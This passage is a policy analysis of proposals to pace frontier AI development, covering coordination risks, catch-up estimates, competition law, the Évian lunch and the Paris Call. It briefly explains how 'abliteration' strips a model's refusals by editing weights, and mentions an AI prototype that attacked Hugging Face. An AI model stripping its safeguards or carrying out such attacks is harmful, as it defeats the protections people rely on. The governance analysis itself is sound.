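1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
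3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, provided each side can verify what the other does.

Mistral and Cohere would each join at the second step if they counted as frontier companies. Moonshot would join only at the third step, through the Chinese government.

In an August post on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". He argued that this would hurt the leading companies' business and help their challengers, including developers of open-weight models.

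This is a generous offer to smaller developers, but it is in tension with Anthropic's own warning in June that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown let "the least cautious actors catch up". The two positions are compatible only if developers that catch up come under the same limits.

If only the leading laboratories slow down, they can delay frontier progress by no more than their initial lead over the followers. Suppose the followers are five months behind and keep their usual pace while the leaders drop to half speed. The followers catch up after ten months. In that time the leaders have made five months' worth of progress instead of ten, so the delay is five months. If the leaders had stopped completely, the followers would have caught up after five months, and the delay would still have been five months.

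Amodei hoped that slowing down might provide an extra year or two for safety research. The best open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, so a slowdown by the leaders alone would provide less time than he hoped. It could provide somewhat longer than four to seven months, because the laboratories' unreleased models are further ahead and because followers that distil leading models would have less to copy. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, which would put Chinese developers in particular further behind.

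*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined American legislation that would include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Such a law could cover new American companies as they reached the frontier, whether or not they volunteered, but it could not slow Moonshot's training in China.

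### The unilateralist's curse

A slowdown is vulnerable to whichever developer is least willing to wait. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg analysed this kind of problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows. All the scientists mean well, but each judges the danger with some error, and the one who acts is the one who has most underestimated it. The more people who can act alone, the more likely one of them is to misjudge the danger badly.

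A simple formula shows how quickly the risk grows. If each of n developers independently takes a harmful step with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 developers and a 5% chance for each, the total chance is 64%. If five of them make an agreement and keep it, the total for the remaining 15 is still 54%. On these numbers, an agreement among five large laboratories achieves rather little.

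However, the result depends on the developers being alike and deciding independently, and neither assumption is very realistic. The table keeps the total at 20 developers and varies the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Nobody bound | Five bound |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 decide independently, with a 5% chance each | 64% | 54% |
| The five that sign are the most careful (1% each, against 6.3% for the others) | 64% | 63% |
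| All face the same conditions, which make the chance 1% each in half of cases and 9% in the other half | 52% | 45% |
| All make the same decision, with a 5% chance that it is the harmful one | 5% | 5% |
| Only the five leaders are able to take the step, with a 5% chance each | 23% | 0% |

The second row is the most worrying for a voluntary agreement. If the companies that sign are the careful ones, binding them removes almost none of the danger. In the third and fourth rows, developers respond to the same events, such as a government order or a test result that alarms all of them. This lowers the total risk but doesn't make a small agreement more effective.

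Developers also influence one another. If Moonshot published a dangerous model, Alibaba might reason that releasing something similar would add little harm. An agreement among the leaders to slow down could ease the pressure on everyone else to hurry, or it could persuade a follower that this was its chance to get ahead.

The last row is the best case for a small group, because when only five companies can build a certain model, binding those five is enough. This fairly describes the first months after a big advance, but it stops being true as other developers catch up.

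Bostrom and his co-authors recommended that people in this position act less readily on their own judgement. They could share evidence before deciding, allow for the fact that others with the same information have held back, or defer to a group decision. Sharing evidence reduces honest mistakes, which is a good reason to hear from every developer that could soon take the step, including open-weight developers. It helps much less when a developer understands the danger and releases the model anyway to win customers. Bostrom and his co-authors also recognised the reverse problem, in which every member has a veto and the most pessimistic one can block something useful. A forum that required unanimous consent for every release would have that problem.

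### How long followers need to catch up

Suppose a leader trains a model today, and a follower has 1/k of its budget. If the cost of training a model of that ability falls by a factor of r every year, the follower can afford it once the cost has fallen by a factor of k. This takes

t = ln k / ln r years

The estimate of r should refer to training, because the price of using a model also depends on how efficiently companies run their servers and how hard they compete for customers. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that, for language models released between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, which makes r about 2.8 before counting cheaper chips. Amodei guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the total improvement was by then about fourfold a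 year.

With r = 4, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget needs

t = ln 10 / ln 4 = 2.30 / 1.39 ≈ 1.7 years

With r = 2.8, the follower needs 2.2 years to catch up. If AI-assisted research raised r to 10, it would need exactly one year. Followers can also increase their budgets. If this follower doubled its spending every year while r stayed at 4, it would catch up in about 1.1 years.

Real followers have caught up faster than the formula predicts. At r = 4, a lag of five months would mean the follower was spending more than half as much as the leader, and Moonshot almost certainly spends much less. Training costs may now be falling faster than either estimate. The formula also assumes that a follower works independently, but in practice it can read published research, hire experienced staff, and distil the leader's model. The formula therefore probably overstates how long a five-member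 agreement could hold without new members, and even so it gives only about two years for a follower with a tenth of the leaders' budget.

### The case for a small group

A group of five companies has ten pairs of members that might disagree about a pause, while a group of 20 has 190. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, by Felstead (2026) of the Center for Law & AI Risk, quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A developer with one strong model and six months of funding would probably disagree with Google about what should lift a pause.

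Checking compliance also gets harder as the number of companies grows. If one trusted evaluator inspects everyone, the work grows with the number of companies rather than the number of pairs of companies, but each inspection is still demanding. Amodei wants evaluators to examine the training process as well as finished models. Few people have the skills to do this, and the inspections would disrupt a company of thirty people much more than Anthropic.

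There is also a theoretical argument for having few competitors. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of safety.

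Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. The model calls this enmity, e. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster. At 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the leader can afford a level of safety of

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

At that safety level, the second team could win only by cutting its own safety so far that winning would not be worth the risk. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leading team can have a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

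More teams make the race closer. If skill is spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the leader's average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. With enmity at 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. These percentages indicate only the direction of the effect, since nobody knows the real values. Extra teams can instead make the race safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking.

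The model supports reducing the number of competitors, but excluding Moonshot from a forum would not take it out of the race. An agreement that really constrained Moonshot would leave one fewer developer willing to cut corners. The model also points to a weakness in Amodei's proposal. Slowing only the leaders shrinks their lead, which leaves less room for safety unless the agreement forces them to keep their standards as rivals approach.

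Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams tend to take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. A forum should therefore be careful about telling members exactly who is ahead. An outside evaluator could check each company's compliance without sharing its test scores with the others, which is another reason to prefer embedded evaluators to direct reports between competitors.

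### Competition law

Competitors that agree to slow down are agreeing to offer customers less than they otherwise would, and competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal in itself, whatever the reasons for it.

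Felstead applies this to *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which an evaluator tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They all resume once the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to pausing.

| Form of pause | Legal risk, according to Felstead | Likely effect on safety |
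|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak, because rivals can carry on |
| Each company has its own contract with a shared auditor | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops the others | Stronger |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with each other | High | Strong if members comply |
| Congress requires developers to pause | Largely removed | Strong within American jurisdiction |

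The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. A safety motive may not protect the companies. Engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the possible harm is so large and would fall on people who never bought the product. But few company lawyers would want to test that, since a company that loses such a case pays three times the damages.

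This helps explain why the Frontier Model Forum exchanges information about dangers but doesn't limit what its members build. An international agreement would face a similar problem in Europe, where Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty expressly forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production or technical development, though it exempts some agreements that bring wider benefits.

On 3 September, the sponsors of three state AI laws urged the laboratories to work together on pacing (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Fifteen days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal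 agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly responded favourably to Amodei's essay on the day he published it. They also cite "Pacing the Frontier" as an earlier stage of the same plan. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

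That concession shows why their case is difficult. The July signatories did ask the government to act, and the September replies supported an idea without setting a speed limit or a date. The plaintiffs must show that these exchanges amounted to an agreement and that subscribers lost something as a result. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from holding the detailed talks that an effective slowdown would need.

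Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver before they began. A promise by federal officials not to prosecute would help only partly, because private customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Congress could protect the companies fully by passing an exemption, but Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, and Trump rejected calls for regulation.

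Some critics distrust the request itself. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to the industry policing itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. Amodei's essays give these critics some grounds for distrust. In August he wrote that pacing would hurt the leading companies' business, but in September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give those companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

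A less ambitious remedy is official guidance. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission say publicly that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. In February 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into cooperation between competitors, which gives them an obvious opportunity to do this. Guidance would make it easier to share test methods and warnings, but would help less with an agreement to stop building.

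### Whether including rivals would reduce the legal risk

In its response to that inquiry, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that the important question is whether cooperation harms consumers, for example by restricting output or excluding competitors. A slowdown by the leading laboratories would restrict output, but it would help competitors rather than exclude them.

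An agreement to slow down restricts output more when more rivals join it. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google slow down, customers who want faster progress can still switch to Mistral, Meta or Moonshot, but they have no alternative if all six slow down. Amodei's plan to leave followers unrestricted is easier to defend on this point, although it would not save an agreement that a court considered illegal in itself.

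Leaving rivals out is a bigger problem when the leaders set standards that others will have to meet. If three closed laboratories agreed on a safety test that no open-weight model could pass, and persuaded cloud companies to host only models that passed, Mistral could reasonably complain that they had shut it out of the market. Giving open-weight and smaller developers a say in the test, and publishing the method, would make that complaint much weaker.

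A forum can safely admit many developers to work on tests, incident reports and research, where including rivals makes the work more useful and easier to defend. Limits on the pace of development, however, would need to bind every developer that reaches the frontier, since otherwise they would gain only a few months. The more companies agree to such limits privately, the more the agreement resembles a cartel. Governments could resolve this by writing the limits into law and applying them to each developer once it reaches a capability threshold. In September the American government showed no interest in doing so, and it could not impose such a law on Moonshot without China's agreement.

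## The Évian lunch and the Paris Call

France twice brought smaller developers together with the large laboratories in 2026. In June, seven smaller companies joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta at a working lunch during the G7 summit in Évian. Six of the seven signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. At least half of the ten companies that signed do not build frontier models. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. The signatories promised to be able to shut down their models, but only where they control them, which excludes downloaded copies.

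### The guest list in Évian

The lunch took place behind closed doors on 17 June, the last day of the summit. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which draws on CNBC's coverage, reports that about a dozen technology executives ate with the G7 leaders. President Trump brought his secretary of state, his commerce secretary and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

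| Country | Companies at the lunch |
|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google DeepMind (based in London), Meta, OpenAI, Salesforce |
| Britain | Synthesia |
| Canada | Cohere |
| France | Mistral |
| Germany | Black Forest Labs |
| Italy | Domyn |
| Japan | Sakana AI |
| India (guest of the G7) | Sarvam AI |

France does not seem to have published a rule for choosing the companies, but the pattern is fairly clear. Every G7 country had at least one company at the lunch, whether or not that company could train a frontier model. Synthesia, for example, makes video avatars, and Black Forest Labs makes image generators. Brazil, Kenya and South Korea were also guests at the summit, but the reported list includes no developers from those countries. The lack of a South Korean developer is a little odd, since Naver and Samsung had both signed the Seoul commitments.

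According to The Next Web, a range of countries was represented because France, that year's G7 president, wanted the discussion to be global and not purely American. Europe's dependence on foreign technology was probably part of the background. SecurityWeek quoted a commentator who described "general anxiety" in Europe about relying on other countries for important strategic infrastructure.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere told the Associated Press that the leaders and executives had discussed several proposals for working together on governance, and that "the consensus was we need something". He argued that democracies should produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable, so that China would not take second place. That is a reasonable goal for a Canadian challenger, but it concerns who builds AI more than how to test it. Several accounts described the lunch as a conversation rather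 than a negotiation, and it produced no binding commitments.

### The coalition that Amodei and Hassabis proposed

At the lunch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, according to two people who spoke to CNBC anonymously. Anthropic declined to comment, so the details are somewhat uncertain.

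One of the sources said Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on the dangers of AI in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence work. He also wanted them to cooperate on structured access to frontier models (controlling who can use a model and on what terms) and on trade in chips and critical components that excludes China.

No list of members has become public. The members would apparently be governments, and Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead them. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said other leaders in the room had also accepted that the United States could take the lead on standards. No account mentions seats for developers. It is also unclear whether China would be excluded from the whole coalition or only from the chip trade.

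Structured access works only for closed models, so a coalition built around it would do little about open-weight ones unless its members also agreed on pre-release tests.

Other countries also had a new reason to hesitate. Five days before the lunch, the American government had imposed the export controls that made Anthropic take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. A coalition member that relied on American models could lose access to them under another such order, unless the coalition's terms ruled that out.

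Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate. The wording OpenAI released does not exclude China. Such a forum could also test open-weight models from Moonshot or Ai2 without admitting either developer to confidential talks, so it suits open-weight models better than Amodei's coalition does.

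### Who signed in Paris

President Macron held the November meeting at the Élysée Palace. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported beforehand that he had invited practitioners, researchers and company executives. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that about 50 people took part in Paris or by video. They included Altman, Amodei, Brad Smith of Microsoft, and Bessent.

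The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Four research and civil-society groups also signed, including LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation. The table shows the ten companies that signed.

| Company | Main AI business | At Évian | Signed in Seoul | Releases weights |
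|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General-purpose models | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | General-purpose models | Yes | Yes | Some models |
| Microsoft | Cloud services and its own models | No | Yes | Some models |
| Mistral AI | General-purpose models | Yes | Yes | Some models |
| Cohere | Language models for businesses | Yes | Yes | Some models |
| Domyn | Language models for regulated industries | Yes | No | Some models |
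| Sakana AI | Research, and systems that combine models | Yes | No | Some models |
| Black Forest Labs | Image models | Yes | No | Some models |
| Synthesia | Video avatars | Yes | No | No |
| Hugging Face | Hosting other developers' models | No | No | Yes |

Eight of the ten on the Paris list had been at the Évian lunch. Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Sarvam were on the Évian guest list but are not on the Paris list. The Canadian government's page also describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, but it lists no capability or safety-record requirements for joining.

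The list changed within a day. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain to the governments and omits Sakana AI from the companies, without explaining either change. Sakana may have withdrawn, or someone may have made a mistake.

### Which signatories build frontier models

None of the official versions defines a frontier model or identifies which signatories make one. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly do. Microsoft has the money to make one and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but it is better known for selling OpenAI's models than its own.

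Whether Mistral and Cohere count as frontier developers depends on the definition. Both signed the Seoul commitments as frontier developers, but the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Moonshot and Z.ai. Mistral might pass the Frontier Model Forum's 12-month test, but it is doubtful that Cohere would. Domyn and Sakana AI work on language models, but neither has been prominent in tests of the most capable ones. Synthesia and Black Forest Labs make specialised products.

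Hugging Face trains small models of its own, but it matters more because it hosts other developers' models. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on its site. If a dangerous open-weight model appeared, Hugging Face could slow its spread more than most companies that train models could.

The distinction matters in practice because the most specific promises in the Paris Call apply only to "developers of frontier models". Synthesia can sign in good faith without being bound by those promises. It knows a lot about preventing impersonation, but the declaration focuses mainly on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, where Synthesia has less to contribute.

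### Testing, alerts and responsibility

In the first of the three main commitments, governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test results, testing tools and instructions for attacking a model to find its faults. Small developers would gain most from this, since they could reuse tests that only a large laboratory could afford to build. But no organisation has the job of running the repository, and the signatories set no date for it.

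The promise on outside testing is weaker than Macron's summary of it. Frontier developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that had never let outsiders test a model before release could continue that practice and argue that it was keeping the promise.

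Elsewhere the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. How much this commitment adds depends on the country. Companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe already have to follow the AI Act. US government review is voluntary, so OpenAI and Anthropic have few federal standards to comply with in the United States.

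The signatories call rapid alert systems for incidents "essential". They want governments and companies to classify incidents the same way and to share timely information on serious cyber incidents, cases where people lose control of an AI system, and early signs of serious harm. However, they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and agree to explore whether a new mechanism would help, and no company has to report anything within a set time.

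The July break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of what such a system would need, because Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, both signed. OpenAI's staff noticed the attack only afterwards, so they could not have used an alert channel to warn Hugging Face during it. But Hugging Face might have used one to warn others earlier.

The declaration mentions alerts between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies. Hosting companies could be included in the alerts between AI companies, since they are more likely than an open-weight developer to notice misuse of a downloaded model.

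Governments and companies both make promises about responsibility. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders, and commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers. Frontier developers accept that they need continuous risk management, thorough internal testing and reporting lines that protect their own researchers. They also promise a governance structure with adequate resources and independent oversight. Open-weight developers can do all of this just as well as closed ones, though the expense would be harder for a company the size of Black Forest Labs to bear if the promises applied to it.

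### What a developer can shut down

Frontier developers commit to build fail-safe mechanisms that can "shut down model operations within their control". The commitment also covers training and internal use, and the mechanisms could involve measures such as restrictions, pauses and shutdowns.

Covering internal use improves on rules that apply only once a model reaches the public. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face, for example, was never meant for release. But a shutdown mechanism is useful only if someone knows to use it, and the declaration sets no threshold at which a developer must do so. Since a restriction also counts, a company might keep the promise by limiting a model's internet access while leaving it running.

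The words "within their control" exclude downloaded weights. Suppose Mistral publishes a model and also sells access to it. If the model turned out to be dangerous, Mistral could stop its own service, end its internal use of the model and cancel training of the next version. None of this would affect a copy that a bank or a criminal gang had downloaded. Mistral could distribute the model with software that needs permission from a Mistral server to start, but anyone with the weights could load them into other software without that restriction.

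Anthropic, by contrast, could in principle stop all authorised use of a Claude model, with help from the cloud companies that also offer it.

Hosting companies could have filled part of the gap for open weights, since they can delete a model or stop the copies they run for customers. But the declaration's call for shutdown mechanisms applies only to frontier developers, so Hugging Face and Microsoft, the two signatories best placed to act against another company's open-weight model, made no specific promise to do so.

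One clause of the declaration deals with open weights. In it, frontier developers accept that people may strip out a model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", and that it matters to reduce this danger without giving up what open weights offer. Abliteration removes a model's refusals without ordinary fine-tuning. It relies on the finding that, in many models, refusing a request depends largely on a single pattern in the model's internal calculations. Someone who has the weights can identify that pattern and edit the weights so that the model no longer produces it.

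The clause acknowledges a risk but doesn't commit anyone to a particular step. It includes no promise to test abliterated versions before release, which OpenAI's study of gpt-oss suggests a developer could reasonably make. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Hugging Face had taken different sides in the summer's argument about open weights, but all four accepted a sentence that recognises both the danger and the benefits. A later agreement could build on that.

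### Who stayed away

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. None of them seems to have publicly explained why. Macron wrote after the meeting that he had obtained commitments from everyone on the three priorities, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that Bessent took part and the United States did not sign.

The American government's general position is a likely reason. EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) reported in October that the White House opposed global governance of AI. The Paris Call is voluntary, but it anticipates common international standards and closer government oversight, so signing it would have fit poorly with that position.

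Google's and Meta's decisions to stay out are harder to explain. Both had signed the White House accord in September, so they don't object to voluntary safety promises as such. Meta had refused to sign the European code of practice, and might distrust a text that mentions oversight by national authorities. That explanation doesn't fit Google, which signed the code. Google's absence is especially surprising because Hassabis had called for international standards while in Évian.

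It is not publicly known whether Macron invited any Chinese developer. Moonshot, then the leading open-weight developer, had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro five days earlier but did not sign the agreement. Neither did Amazon or Nvidia, two of the richest American companies that publish weights. The clause on abliteration therefore lacks the signatures of most of the developers whose open-weight models are powerful enough for it to matter.

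Germany and Italy were also absent from both lists of governments, although the German company Black Forest Labs and the Italian company Domyn had signed. Including the United States, three of the seven G7 members were absent. France had invited a company from each country, but not all of those companies' governments signed.

### The complaint that the text lacks teeth

CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, complained that the declaration lacks teeth, Stanciuc reported. No signatory seems to have replied in public.

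The official text largely supports the complaint. It sets no shared limit on risk, no deadline for the common framework and no penalty for a developer that ignores it, and it assigns nobody to check who complies. It also lacks the danger thresholds and the promise to stop that were in the Seoul commitments, which half of the Paris companies had never signed.

One can fairly argue that the Paris Call builds on the Seoul commitments and does not replace them. The promises OpenAI and Mistral made in 2024 still stand, and the Paris Call adds shutdown mechanisms during training, common reporting of results and some protection for whistleblowers. But it does nothing to make Mistral publish its overdue safety framework.

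The published texts show small signs of bargaining over the wording. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian text does not. The word may have been added late or accidentally left out in copying. The signatories did not say who would carry out the verification.

### Britain and the 2027 G20

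The declaration does not schedule a follow-up meeting, but Britain intends to take up much of the same agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham, the prime minister, wants to use that role to broker a global AI agreement and has presented Britain as an honest broker. He joined Macron's meeting in November. *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that he promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, advance work on international standards and offer the expertise of the AI Security Institute. It does not mention Britain signing anything.

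On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that countries should unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems (the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). He is asking other governments to support what he calls the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists its four parts:

- human intervention when AI goes wrong
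- disclosure of risks and reporting of incidents
- independent safety checks
- safeguards against misuse

All four have close counterparts in the Paris Call. The AI Security Institute was due to propose standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December. These standards could supply some of the detail the Paris text lacks. The institute has tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which should help it write standards that work for open-weight models, for example by requiring tests of altered versions. A standard for human intervention will be harder to write, because the only person able to intervene in a downloaded model may be the one misusing it.

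The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover the home countries of Google, Meta and Moonshot. It would need both governments' consent. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report in December, described American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

Britain has not yet explained how developers would take part. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a foreign office minister, asked about the G20 plans, promised full details of Britain's priorities after the Miami summit. Burnham has asked developers to disclose their risks and offered the institute's help in assessing their models. A small open-weight developer could accept that offer without a seat at the G20, if the institute had the staff to test its model before release.
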